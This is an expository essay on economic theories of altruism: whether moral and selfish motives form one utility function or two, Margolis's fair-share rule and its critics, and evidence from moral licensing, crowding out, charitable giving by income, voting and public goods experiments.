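For example, suppose a responder values each dollar at 1, her μ is 3, and P is 0 for refusing an offer. If the proposer offers an 8-to-2 split but could have offered an even one, she thinks accepting is rather wrong, so P is −1 for accepting. Accepting is then worth 2 − 3 = −1, less than the 0 she gets from refusing, so she refuses. If the proposer's only alternative was a 10-to-0 split, she sees nothing wrong with accepting, so P is 0 and she takes the $2.

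This function can also account for the effects of wording. In one experiment, responders turned down more offers when the instructions described doing so as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than as "reducing the proposer's payoff", which people rated as morally worse. The same explanation could apply to the Wall Street Game and the Community Game, which are identical under Margolis's formula.

Because P can take any value, a theorist who infers it from what people did can posit a new taste for each act, which is what Stigler and Becker wanted to avoid. Capraro and Perc propose asking people how right they think each action is, then testing how well those ratings and the payoffs together predict choices. A regression gives the average μ. This makes the theory testable, although people who intend to keep the money may be quick to decide that keeping it is fair.

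There is some evidence that μ carries over from one situation to another. In *Do the right thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) argue that people differ in how much utility they get from doing right in general. In their experiments, people who chose whichever option the instructions presented as moral also tended to give and cooperate more in other games. Capraro and Perc add that asking people what they thought was morally right raised online donations to charities by 44 percent.

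Other economists use a similar formula with social norms, meaning what people think others would approve of. Capraro and Perc favour personal norms for anonymous choices, partly because, in one experiment, advice about what others approved of made people more generous only when their choices were public. They describe their function as "just a first candidate" and suspect that some people follow personal norms while others follow social norms.

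### What one function can get wrong

Defenders of a single function need Smith's choices to be consistent, but they do not have to show that he has no inner conflicts or that people are good at introspection. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested consistency by having people repeatedly divide money with someone else, varying the amount to divide and the cost of giving a dollar. A person who once chose division A when B was affordable should not later choose B when A would have left money to spare. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences and a New Model*, report that 98 percent of the subjects passed.

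Someone who added S and G with a fixed weight would also pass, so the result does not rule out two utilities. Economists dispute whether such a sum still counts as two utilities. The result does mean that these choices can be explained without two utilities or two parties.

Single-function models can also fail tests, which counts in their favor as theories. Cox and Sadiraj gave 30 people $10 each and let them send any of it to a partner who also had $10. The partner received three dollars for every dollar sent. Someone who dislikes having less than the partner, and has no other concern for the partner, should send nothing because the two start out equal, but 19 of the 30 sent money. In another experiment, 33 people chose among three ways of paying a group. Their own payoff and the lowest payoff were the same in all three. A well-known model predicted that they would choose the option with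 the largest total, but only five did.

Cox and Sadiraj replaced these models with another single function, in which people value other people's money but, given a choice between two mirror-image splits, prefer the one that favours themselves. This function fits most of their data. But Van Leeuwen and Alger estimate that most people dislike being behind, whereas most of Cox and Sadiraj's subjects paid to put themselves further behind. Economists can easily estimate these parameters, but so far they have had trouble finding values that hold across different kinds of games.

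### Is duty a taste?

All of these models treat duty as one of a person's tastes, which is Etzioni's complaint. The usual reply is that wanting others to do well is not the same as wanting pleasure. A utility function ranks what a person would choose, and a parent whose function includes a daughter's welfare may be aiming only at her welfare.

Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, separates out a part of the utility function called felicity, which covers a person's own economic well-being. An altruist maximises a weighted sum of their own felicity and other people's. Felicity excludes freedom from guilt, because otherwise helping someone in order to avoid guilt would not be altruistic. The function is the same whether the altruist acts from guilt, sympathy or duty to God.

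This works better for some moral terms than others. If a warm glow is literally a pleasant feeling, then Etzioni is right, and the imaginary pill that produced the feeling without the fast would do just as well as fasting. The pill would not help someone with Capraro and Perc's function, because P depends on whether they kept the fast, not on how they feel afterwards. Nor would it help homo moralis, who cares about what would happen if everyone broke the fast.

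The reply also has the drawback that Povey's function leaves out people's reasons. The function therefore cannot predict that the diner who avoids steak on principle might eat it if it were grown in a laboratory.

A weighted sum also implies that a high enough salary would outweigh duty, as Margolis's formula did for the job applicant who would never forge a degree. An economist can avoid this by capping v. If no salary can add more than 50 to her utility, and forging the degree subtracts 60, she will refuse to forge it at any salary. Her single function then produces the same choices as an absolute rule, although in the model she still weighs her honesty against the money.

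## Does a trading rule turn two utilities into one?

If Smith adds G to S at a fixed weight and picks the option with the highest sum, it is hard to see why this counts as two utilities rather than one. Margolis's weight changes as Smith gives, and Etzioni wanted no common scale, so it is less obvious that their theories reduce to one function. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a few economists debated whether such theories added a second utility or only wrote a single one in two parts.

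### Brennan, Lutz and Isaac

The economist Timothy Brennan (1989), in *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, began with the assumption that a person can rank all the actions open to them, which he called the single utility assumption. He explained that economists find it attractive partly because it is hard to say what choosing means if the chooser cannot rank the options. Economists also use the ranking to judge policies. Suppose a town closes a park and cuts taxes, which raises Smith's S and lowers his G. Unless some ranking covers both effects, nobody can say whether the change made Smith better off.

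According to Rowen and Dietrich, Brennan also asked which preferences should take priority in a conflict. The fact that people hold their moral preferences on reflection is not enough to give those preferences priority, because people also plan murders on reflection. Nor should a majority's racist preferences automatically override one person's self-interested wish for equality, even if they express the will of society. This objection does not apply to Margolis's rule, which gives neither utility a fixed priority.

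Lutz (1993), whose own economics rested on the idea of a dual self, defended the second utility in *The Utility of Multiple Utility*. The reply drew on writers who thought that people judge their preferences as well as having them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. The philosopher Charles Taylor pointed out that people judge a motive by its worth as well as its strength, so someone may strongly want revenge and despise that desire. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished changes in values, which people argue about with others and with themselves, from changes in taste, which they don't argue about.

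A person's judgement of a motive can differ from the motive's strength, and this difference matters for behaviour. Suppose two smokers each buy a packet a day, but one enjoys smoking and the other wishes every day to be rid of the craving. A utility function fitted to their purchases will be the same for both. If a clinic offers a treatment that removes the craving, though, only the second smoker is likely to want it. Brennan's planned murder is no objection to this argument, which requires only that judgement and strength can differ, not that the judgement is always moral.

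Brennan (1993) maintained his criticism in *The Futility of Multiple Utility*. A defender of the single-utility view can say that the second smoker has one more preference than the first, for a life without the craving, and that a function covering both cigarettes and cravings would predict the visit to the clinic. Sen's ranking of rankings, in which a person compares whole sets of preferences, can also end in a single utility. Musialik and Musialik note that Etzioni himself made this objection to Thaler and Shefrin. Etzioni argued that theirs is a single-utility theory at a higher level, because the planner's function determines the final choice.

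Isaac (1997) turned this kind of objection into a dilemma for any theory with two utilities. If the theory has no rule for how people settle conflicts between their motives, it predicts nothing in the cases for which the theorist wanted a second utility. If it has such a rule, and people settle the conflicts consistently, they choose as if they were maximising a single function, which Isaac called formal commensurability. This requires only that an observer could afterwards describe people's behaviour as if they had calculated in common units, whether or not they did.

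Isaac's main example is Etzioni's idea of a balance between pleasure and morality. If people strike the balance consistently, some function describes it. Isaac also pointed out that Etzioni had accepted that people are less likely to keep a moral commitment when it requires a large sacrifice, which sounds like a trade-off. In a footnote, Isaac added that Etzioni had granted one function might be formally possible.

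Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson granted the formal point, writing that one could perhaps model a committed person as maximising utility, but "it seems enlightening not to do so." Isaac asked why it was enlightening. Isaac argued that having two utilities does not explain inner conflict, because people also agonise between a relaxing holiday and an exhilarating one, and a second function does not explain how they decide. Isaac also did not think that a second utility made a theory apply more widely. For example, many people tip a waiter in a restaurant they will never visit again. A theorist can attribute this to a separate utility for fairness or to a taste for fair exchange within a single function, and either explanation also covers other situations in which people return a service.

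Rowen and Dietrich thought that a person in a single-utility model does the right thing partly for the utility it brings, which suits a parent who rescues a daughter but not a stranger's rescuer, who acts from duty alone. They still chose a single function because it allows people to trade moral aims off against selfish ones. In their model, two people decide whether to give each other money, and each behaves ethically only if doing so brings more utility than keeping everything. This is close to Etzioni's complaint that economists expect people to be moral only as long as it benefits them. The complaint applies only if utility is some kind of benefit to the chooser, and not just a number that tracks preference.

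### One function for Smith

In the worked example, Isaac's argument is correct, and a few lines of algebra prove it. Smith stops giving when

0.01 × s = 3.2 × (g/s)

Dividing both sides by g × s gives

0.01/g = 3.2/s²

The left side now depends only on what he gives and the right side only on what he keeps. Consider the single function

U = b ln g − k/s

with b = 0.01 and k = 3.2. One more dollar of giving raises U by b/g, and one more dollar for himself raises it by k/s². Someone who maximises U therefore moves money from one use to the other until b/g = k/s², which is the fair-share condition.

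With an income of $100, Smith gives $20 and keeps $80. The last dollar he gives is worth 0.01/20 = 0.0005, and the last dollar he keeps is worth 3.2/6,400 = 0.0005. The algebra doesn't depend on his income, so the two conditions agree at every income. Before the two conditions are met, Smith follows the fair-share rule and gives the next dollar whenever G' is greater than W × S', which is true exactly when b/g is greater than k/s². Each dollar he gives therefore raises U, and he stops where U is highest.

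The result does not depend on the particular numbers. At any combination of s and g, the fair-share rule determines how much of his own spending Smith would give up to put another dollar into the group's. An economist can use these rates to draw curves through combinations that are equally good for him, and then number the curves from worst to best. Any smooth version of the rule has such a function, as long as he divides one budget between two uses. (With three or more uses, the rates may not fit together into a single ranking, so the theorist has to check.)

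Musialik and Musialik describe Margolis's theory as an involuntary reduction to one utility, and they are right about this example. But U measures neither Smith's interests nor the group's, because the trading rule has changed the shape of both functions. S was ln s, but the corresponding term in U is −3.2/s. G rose by 0.01 with every dollar, but its term in U is 0.01 ln g, so Smith's twentieth dollar adds only a twentieth as much to U as his first, though it does the charity just as much good.

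### Past giving and future plans

U covers how Smith uses a whole year's money. Suppose an economist sees only what he does from July on, when he has $50 left. If Smith spent $50 on himself by the end of June and gave nothing, he will give $20. If he spent $30 on himself and gave $20, he will give nothing. In both cases he has the same $50 and the same charity to give to, so no function of his options in July can predict both choices.

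The remedy is to include what he did earlier. If he had already given g₀ and spent s₀ on himself, the function becomes

U = 0.01 × ln(g₀ + g) − 3.2/(s₀ + s)

This gives the right answer in both cases. Isaac allows for functions of this kind, in which utility depends on the person's circumstances as well as on the action. They are useful only if the economist can observe the circumstances or a proxy for them. In Smith's case, the economist would have to observe his past gifts and decide how far back to count them.

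The past can also matter when the two motives have different attitudes to the future. Smith may care much less about his own dinner next year than about tonight's, but as much about next year's flood as about this year's. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that no fixed way of combining such motives works in general. ("Non-Markovian" means that the value of an action depends on what happened earlier as well as on the present situation.)

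Pitis illustrates the problem with the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but each day's delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day's delay reduces this by only a tenth. Adding these up over an endless future gives the following totals.

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
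| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Today, the person values tomorrow's play at only 0.25 and tomorrow's work at 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, they value play at 0.5 again and work at 0.3, so they put off work for another day. They do this every day and end up with the worst plan in the table.

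Pitis's theorem starts from conditions that seem mild. The person's preferences between gambles are consistent, both for each motive and overall. If two prospects rank equally on every motive, the person is indifferent between them. The person's preferences today about tomorrow match the ones they will have tomorrow. Each motive has some effect on the overall preferences, and the method of combining motives has to work for any pair of them.

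A theorem of Harsanyi's shows that, under the first two conditions, the overall value is a weighted sum of the values of the separate motives. Call the weights w₁ and w₂, and let d₁ and d₂ be the fractions of their value that the two motives keep after a day's delay. Today, the person values what happens from tomorrow onwards at

w₁d₁V₁ + w₂d₂V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are what it will be worth to each motive when tomorrow comes. Tomorrow, the person will value it at w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The two sums always rank plans in the same order only if the first is a fixed multiple of the second, which requires d₁ and d₂ to be equal. If the motives discount the future at different rates, the conditions contradict each other. If they discount it at the same rate, the problem disappears.

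Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each day, the person multiplies each weight by that motive's discount. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while work has a weight of 0.9 and is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The person gave them the same values the day before, so the person keeps to the plan. This method requires one extra number for each motive.

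The drawback is that the first day's preferences then govern every later day. Play's weight keeps shrinking compared with work's, and the person never plays again. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade. In one example, someone gradually comes to value an occasional day off. With a little fading, they play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day.

The theorem gives a reason to expect weights that depend on history, but not the weights Margolis proposed. In the work and play example, the weights shift towards the more patient motive as time passes, whatever the person does. Under the fair-share rule, they shift towards S because Smith has given. In both cases, a single utility function can still represent the person's choices if it includes a record of the past.

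### Choices that depend on the menu

Isaac's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a rule settles every conflict but does so inconsistently. For example, the resident with a free Saturday scores the options as follows.

| | S | G |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the kitchen | 5 | 0 |
| Mow a neighbour's lawn | 3 | 3 |
| Clean up the river | 1 | 6 |

Suppose the resident considers only the options whose G is within 3 of the highest G available, and picks the one with the highest S. Offered the kitchen and the lawn, the resident paints the kitchen. Offered the lawn and the river, the resident mows the lawn. But offered the kitchen and the river, the resident cleans up the river, because the kitchen falls 6 short on G. These preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can represent. A theorist who knows S, G and the rule can still predict every choice, including the lawn when all three options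 are available.

An economist could restore a single function by describing each option more fully, as with the guest who avoids the largest slice of cake. The description would include whether the option falls too far short of the best one for the group. Isaac was wary of taking this far. If the description of an option can include the whole menu, the same option never appears on two menus, so no choices can contradict the function. Adding one fact, chosen in advance, keeps the theory testable. But here that fact is the shortfall on G, which the economist cannot measure without keeping G as a separate function.

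Kavka's games between inner parties also predict choices without a common scale. Musialik and Musialik consider them the most promising reply to Isaac, but admit that the approach is not yet an alternative to the standard theory of choice.

### A motive that always wins

Some people may never trade one motive for the other. Suppose a woman always does what is best for the group, and considers her own interests only when options are equally good for it. If G and S both vary continuously, no utility function describes her. The function would have to give each level of G its own interval of numbers, so that more S could get a higher number than less S at that level, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction. But G has as many levels as a line has points, which is more than there are fractions.

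She still has a complete ranking, because for any two options she knows which she prefers. Brennan's single utility assumption therefore holds for her even though no utility function exists. But she violates continuity, one of Pitis's conditions. If she prefers a raise to no raise, and no raise to telling a lie, continuity requires her to accept a gamble between the raise and the lie over no raise when the risk of the lie is small enough. Because she always puts honesty first, she would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk.

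Few people have absolute priorities. Anyone who drives to work accepts a small risk of killing a pedestrian for a shorter journey. Isaac doubted that such priorities were relevant in practice. A capped function can also produce the same choices as an absolute priority, as it did for the applicant who would never forge a degree.

White (2006), in *Multiple utilities and weakness of will*, argues that an absolute duty does not require a second utility either. White's Kantian model puts moral duties, ordinary preferences and constraints in a single ranking. White thinks several utilities are necessary only to explain why people sometimes fail to do what they have decided is right. The applicant might resolve not to forge the degree, then forge it an hour before the deadline while hating herself for it. A single ranking inferred from her action would put forging first, even though she did not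 rank it first.

### No settled rate of exchange

Finally, a person may have no fixed view of how much G a given amount of S is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes this case, in which values have no common measure. It differs from a tie. Suppose a man can't choose between a job abroad at $80,000 and staying to look after his sick mother. If he valued the two options exactly equally, an extra dollar of salary would decide it, so if he is still undecided at $81,000, he did not value them equally.

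*incomparable outcomes multiple utility functions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction with games. The slightest advantage decides between two equal games, but a range of advantages can fail to decide between two incomparable ones. One contributor suspects that something similar happens when two systems in the brain produce different values.

The man will have to choose eventually, and he might go abroad one year and stay at home the next with nothing else changed. Broome held that a person who has no consistent way of settling conflicts between morality and self-interest is not acting on rational principles at all. Isaac, who otherwise defends the single function, disagrees because the man may have a sound moral theory and know how to advance his career, and so can pursue either aim rationally. He lacks only a principle for choosing between them, and Isaac doubts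 that reason can supply one.

Edmonds argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that it is circular to treat the man's choice as proof that he had a rate of exchange. Etzioni made much the same objection about the bottle of wine. A function inferred from the man's choice explains nothing until it also predicts what he does in another situation.

Edmonds gives the example of chess players, who judge a position by the pieces they have left, the central squares they control and the time on the clock. How much of one they would give up for another varies with the position and the opponent, and Edmonds takes this as a sign that no single function guides them. But chess programs combine such indicators into one score that estimates how likely each side is to win. The changing trade-offs follow from that score, so trade-offs can vary with the situation and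 still serve a single aim. The man with the sick mother is a better example for Edmonds, because his career and his duty do not obviously serve any further aim.

### What is left of the dispute

When Smith settles his conflicts consistently, an economist can predict how much Smith will give at a new income from U alone. S and G still matter when something other than his income changes.

Suppose the economist has worked out from Smith's gifts to one charity at many different incomes that b is 0.01 and k is 3.2. The charity then finds a way to do twice as much good with each dollar. An economist who thinks of b as the strength of Smith's taste for giving will leave it at 0.01 and still predict a gift of $20 at an income of $100. An economist who knows that b is the good a dollar does will double it and predict about $30. If the newspapers report that the director has stolen all the donations,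 the first economist will still expect $20, and the second will expect Smith to give nothing.

The first economist could reply that b should depend on what the charity achieves. That is a good reply, and it keeps one function. But one part of the function then depends on the group's interests and another on Smith's, and the economist has to know which is which. Margolis would have to concede that there is only one function, but he would keep most of what he wanted from the second.

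Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, quotes two defenders of the standard model, Herbert Gintis and Dirk Helbing, who wrote that it "expresses but does not explain" people's preferences. Hodgson thinks this seriously limits the model's use for policy, because a government has to know what motivates people before it can influence them. If Smith gives because of the good his money does, a government that wants him to give more could publish evidence of what charities achieve. If he gives for the warm glow, that evidence may not affect him much, and thanking donors might work better.

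## Do people give as the fair-share rule predicts?

Andreoni's single utility function with a warm glow often predicts the same gifts as Margolis's rule, so a pattern of giving that fits the rule isn't necessarily a reason to prefer it. Each prediction therefore has to be tested both for whether people behave that way and for whether Andreoni's function predicts different behavior.

Four predictions can be tested this way. Smith should give less once he has given. He should cut his gift only partly when other people's gifts reduce the need for it. He should give a larger share of his income as he gets richer. And he should vote for the sake of the group, even if he gives little to charity.

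### After a good deed

Psychologists call it moral licensing when people who have just behaved well go on to behave worse or less generously. In a typical experiment, some participants do, recall or imagine a good deed while others do something neutral, and then everyone gets a chance to donate, help or cheat. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such experiments, measuring the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. A gap of 0.2 is small, and means that a random person from the good-deed group would behave worse than a random person from the neutral group about 56 percent of the time.

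In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015), Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect size of 0.31. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that experiments with no effect often go unpublished. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken's group had tried to repeat a well-known experiment in which people who wrote about their own good traits gave less to charity. They failed all three times, with 105, 150 and 940 participants.

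Amanda Rotella and colleagues updated the count in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), which covers 155 effects from 115 studies and 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.21 overall, 0.26 in published work and only 0.02 in unpublished work. When they corrected for publication bias, the average fell slightly below zero.

The exception was people who gave their answers directly to an experimenter or knew that others would see them. For them, the gap was 0.65 before the correction and 0.51 after it. When nobody was watching, it was 0.13 before and about zero after. The size of the gap for watched participants is very uncertain, because the figure comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and the corrected estimate could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.79.

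Margolis's weight W depends on how much Smith has given, regardless of who saw him give it. If people ease off only in front of an audience, they are probably looking after their reputations. Rotella and colleagues suggest that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one, so people who have already made a good impression can do a little less. Neither W nor a warm glow that people feel in private explains why they would ease off only in front of an audience.

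Most of these meta-analyses left out studies in which researchers expected good deeds to lead to more good deeds. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) included them, for a total of 217 effects and 31,242 participants. The average effect was close to zero, but it combined three different patterns.

| What people could do next | Number of effects | Average gap |
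|---|---|---|
| Something bad, such as cheating | 67 | 0.25 (licensing) |
| Something good, in most experiments | 109 | near zero |
| Something good, after agreeing to a small request | 37 | −0.44 (consistency) |

Smith's next gift belongs in one of the lower two rows, where past generosity makes no difference or makes people more generous. The bottom row covers "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which someone asks for a small favour and then a larger one. In one, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Under the fair-share rule, the small favour should have made them slightly less willing. One explanation is that people who have helped once start to think of themselves as helpers. A defender of Margolis could say instead that the favour taught them how badly the hospital needed blood, which would raise G', but this explanation is less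 simple.

An experiment in *Altruism begets altruism* tested this with money. Some participants had to opt out of giving to charity and others had to opt in, which made the first group twice as likely to donate. The experimenters later asked everyone for another donation, and found that earlier giving led to more giving. The fair-share rule predicts the opposite, as does Andreoni's function if each further dollar of giving brings less warm glow. To explain the result, either theory would need something like Stigler and Becker's account of music, in which practice increases the appetite for it.

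### From one gift to the next

Many licensing experiments are weak tests of the rule because they ask people to write about their own kindness, which doesn't change g. Records of successive gifts are better tests.

Suppose Smith has given his usual $20 out of $100 when a second charity, which does as much good per dollar as the first, calls unexpectedly. Under the fair-share rule, he gives it nothing because he has already reached the balance. Under Andreoni's function, he also gives nothing if the glow comes from his total giving for the year. If each gift produces its own glow, he gives the second charity about $15, bringing his total to about $35. He gives it less than the first because he now has less to spend.

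UniDistance's *Net effects of moral licensing* reports two laboratory experiments on charitable giving that found this last pattern. Participants who had already donated gave less at the next opportunity, but they gave more in total than people who had the same amount of money and only one chance to donate. In the second experiment, people responded to each extra opportunity whenever it came.

A defender of Margolis could reply that people start a new count with every request. Smith would then treat his remaining $80 as a new income and give the second charity about $14, almost the same as if he got a separate warm glow from each gift. But this version of the rule leaves out past gifts, and counting them was what distinguished the rule from a warm glow.

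Disaster appeals test the fair-share rule on a much larger scale. Suppose an earthquake in March makes giving unusually effective for a few weeks, and Smith sends $8 more than he had planned to give by then. Afterward, he has the same reasons to give as before the earthquake but a higher g. If he counts his giving by the year, the rule predicts that he will give $8 less than planned over the rest of the year.

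Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) looked for such a fall after major appeals. Gifts to the charity running the appeal rose and did not later drop below normal. Gifts to other charities also rose during the appeal but then fell by a similar amount, so donors had only made those gifts earlier. Civil Society's *Large fundraising appeals do not 'cannibalise' other donations, according to new study*, which covered a talk by Smith, gave the sample as 107,559 account holders and six British disaster appeals between 2009 and 2014. These donors seem to have added the emergency gifts to their usual giving, which does not fit a rule that counts giving by the year.

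Scharf and colleagues explain the pattern with a warm glow in which one gift can partly substitute for another, across charities and across time. This explanation fits because it is more flexible than the fair-share rule. Gee and Meer (2019), in *The Altruism Budget*, reviewed the wider evidence on whether people have a fixed amount of generosity. They found mixed evidence for gifts made at the same time, but concluded that giving now does not seem to reduce giving later.

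### When other people give

A pure altruist who is taxed to fund a charity cuts their own gift to it by the same amount. Economists call this complete crowding out. Laboratory estimates of crowding out have ranged from none to complete, with most in between. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, thought the estimates differed partly because experimenters had measured crowding out at different levels of need.

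To control the level of need, the experimenters had the Red Cross pair each of 85 University of Pittsburgh students with a different child whose home had just had a serious fire. The student could spend any part of $40 or $46 on books for the child, a foundation added a fixed sum, and nobody else gave the child books. Each student made six decisions with different amounts, and the experimenters carried out one chosen at random.

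To imitate a tax that moves $6 from the student to the child, the experimenters compared the same student in two situations. In one, the student had $46 and the foundation gave $4. In the other, the student had $40 and the foundation gave $10. They then made the same comparison with the foundation's gift rising from $28 to $34.

The fair-share rule also predicts these choices if we assume that S is the logarithm of what Smith keeps, that W rises in proportion to g/s, and that G' halves when the child's total doubles. Suppose also that he gives $23 out of $40 when the foundation gives $4. The rule then determines his gifts in the other cases, and the table shows his predicted crowding out beside the students'.

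| Foundation's gift rises | Students' crowding out | Smith's under the fair-share rule |
|---|---|---|
| From $4 to $10 | 97% | 77% |
| From $28 to $34 | 82% | 69% |

At the lower level, the students behaved almost exactly like people who cared only about the child's books, but at the higher level they clearly also cared about giving something themselves. As the child gets more books, another book matters less, and the wish to have given something becomes a larger part of the reason for giving. The evidence that crowding out fell is moderate. If it had not fallen, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 7 percent of the time.

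The students' choices when only the foundation's gift changed support the same conclusion. For each extra dollar from the foundation, they cut their own gifts by 64 cents at the lower level and by about 42 cents at the higher level. In the earlier example, a stranger's $10 made no difference to Smith because his charity was so large that the money hardly changed what the next dollar could do. When the recipient is a single child with a few books, $10 greatly changes what the next dollar can do.

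So people respond both to the good their gift does and to having given it, as Margolis claimed. But Andreoni's function predicts this too, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues designed the experiment to test that function. Both theories predict the fall in crowding out, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

The relative size of the two motives fits Margolis's rule less well. When Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues fitted a warm-glow function to all the students together, warm glow made up only about 3 percent of the combined weight on warm glow and altruism. Fitting each student separately, they classed 37 of the 85 as caring only about the child's total, 33 as having both motives and 8 as caring only about warm glow. Most of the others always gave everything or nothing. Six choices are not many for classifying a person, but if those 37 really cared only about the total, their own past giving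 had no effect on W, and the rule does not describe them.

Glow can still be important for ordinary charities despite its small weight. On the same estimates, once others have given a child about $62, glow is practically the only reason for a student with $40 to add more, and most charities raise far more than $62.

### Richer and poorer givers

In the worked example, if Smith's income rises 10 percent from $100, his gift rises by about 17 percent. The exact figure depends on the formulas, but under the rule he should give a larger share of his income as it rises, unless the good done by each dollar falls.

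The Pittsburgh students gave about half their money on average, but only 32 to 41 cents of each extra dollar. The share they gave therefore tended to fall as they had more to spend. This is not a fair test of the rule, because the more they gave, the less the child needed another book.

Tax records cover gifts to charities that are too large for one donor to affect. Among Americans who list their donations on their tax returns, the share of income given tends to be high at low incomes, lowest in the upper middle and higher again among the very rich. The high figures at low incomes are misleading because taxpayers usually list their gifts only when their deductions exceed a standard allowance. The poorer people who list gifts therefore include unusually many large donors.

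Surveys avoid this problem by including people who claim no deduction, and many of them show a flatter pattern. But Russell James and Deanna Sharpe still found a U-shaped pattern using a survey of household spending in 2007. They traced much of the high rate of giving at low incomes to a small minority of poorer households that gave away at least a tenth of their income, while most poor households gave little or nothing.

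Comparing rich and poor people also mixes income with age, religion and upbringing, so following the same people over time is better. Gerald Auten, Holger Sieg and Charles Clotfelter did this in 2002 with American tax returns from 1979 to 1993. They estimated that a lasting 10 percent rise in income increased gifts by less than 10 percent. By that estimate, people give a smaller share of their income as they get richer, contrary to the rule.

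Margolis could answer that taxes count towards g. Under a progressive income tax, people with higher incomes pay a larger share of their income, so tax and gifts together might well rise as the rule requires. This answer is reasonable only if taxes are counted consistently, so a defender must also expect a tax rise that pays for public services to reduce voluntary gifts, much as earlier gifts would.

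Income can separate the two theories in principle. Once the theorist has settled what counts as giving, the fair-share rule must predict that people give a larger share of their income as they get richer. Andreoni's function predicts the same for Smith with the weights used earlier. But without the term for the charity's total, it predicts that he gives about 13 percent at every income, and other curves would produce a falling share. The evidence from tax returns is mostly against the fair-share rule.

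### Voting for other people's sake

Voting is the prediction for which the arithmetic is kindest to Margolis. The calculation by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan starts from the fact that, in a close election with n voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly K/n, where K depends on how close the election is. If the better candidate would bring a benefit b to each of M citizens, one vote is worth on average

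(K/n) × M × b = K × b × (M/n)

to the group. The number of voters matters only through M/n, the number of people who benefit for each person who votes. This is about the same in a town as in a country.

If K is 10 and b is $100, a vote in a country with 100 million voters and 50 million people who benefit is worth $500, as in the earlier example. A vote is also worth $500 in a town with 100,000 voters, where the chance of deciding the result is one in 10,000 and 50,000 people benefit. To a selfish voter who gains $100 from the right result, a vote is worth one cent in the town and a thousandth of a cent in the country.

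The calculation also explains why turnout does not collapse. If half the voters stayed home, each remaining vote would be twice as likely to decide the result and so worth $1,000 to the group. That higher value would lead some of those who stayed home to vote again.

In 2006, the political scientist James Fowler tested whether concern for others is linked to voting. Students played a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Fowler compared how much they shared with whether they voted in real elections. Those who shared more were more likely to vote, chiefly if they also identified strongly with a party. This pattern makes sense if people vote to help others, since a generous person who sees no difference between the parties has no reason to think voting would help anyone. If sharing and voting both came from a general habit of doing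 what others expect, the link between them would not obviously depend on party.

Fowler's result does not favour the fair-share rule, because it compares generous people with less generous ones and does not show W rising within a person. A single function can describe these people equally well by giving each a different altruism weight, which is how much another's payoff counts relative to one's own.

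Finding that a recent gift made people less likely to vote would distinguish the fair-share rule from other models. In the earlier example, however, the group gained 50 times as much from Smith's vote as he gave up by casting it, so he would stay home only if he had already given an enormous amount. The effect could appear only in an election with small stakes or a large lead. A researcher could ask a random half of a town's residents for a donation the week before such an election, then test whether donating reduced turnout among those who gave.

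### Why contributions fall

Margolis's own tests used public goods games, in which the experimenter knows exactly how much each contribution costs the giver and benefits the group. In a common version, five players each receive some money in every round and can put any amount of it into a shared pot. Each dollar in the pot pays 50 cents to every player, so the contributor loses 50 cents and the group gains a net $1.50. Players typically start by contributing about half their money, and by the tenth round they contribute only 15 to 25 percent.

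The fair-share rule does not predict this decline. A dollar does the same good in the tenth round as in the first. If Smith's account starts when he enters the laboratory, his growing winnings should make him more generous, as in the worked example, where he gave $20 of his first $100 and $41 of his second. If he counts the winnings as a small addition to his yearly income, his contributions should stay about level. Andreoni's function does not predict the decline either.

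One explanation is conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others contribute more. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, and nearly a third would contribute nothing regardless of what the others contributed. Contributions fall because many conditional cooperators contribute slightly less than the others' average. If everyone contributed 90 percent of the previous round's average, a group that started at 50 percent would be at 19 percent by the tenth round.

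Later experimenters have found the same types of player in person, online and in several cultures, according to *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives*, which looks for similar behaviour outside the laboratory. If these players' choices are deliberate, they are evidence against both theories in their simple forms. In this game another player's contribution changes neither what Smith's dollar achieves nor what he has already given, so under both theories it should not affect his choice. Conditional cooperators behave more as Sugden's principle of reciprocity requires.

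Another explanation is that many players don't at first understand that contributing costs them money. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban (2002) tested this in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* by having some people play with computers instead of other people. Nobody else gained from these players' contributions, so contributing was presumably a mistake. By this measure, confusion accounted for about half of all cooperation in the ordinary game, and the whole decline could be explained by players gradually ceasing to be confused.

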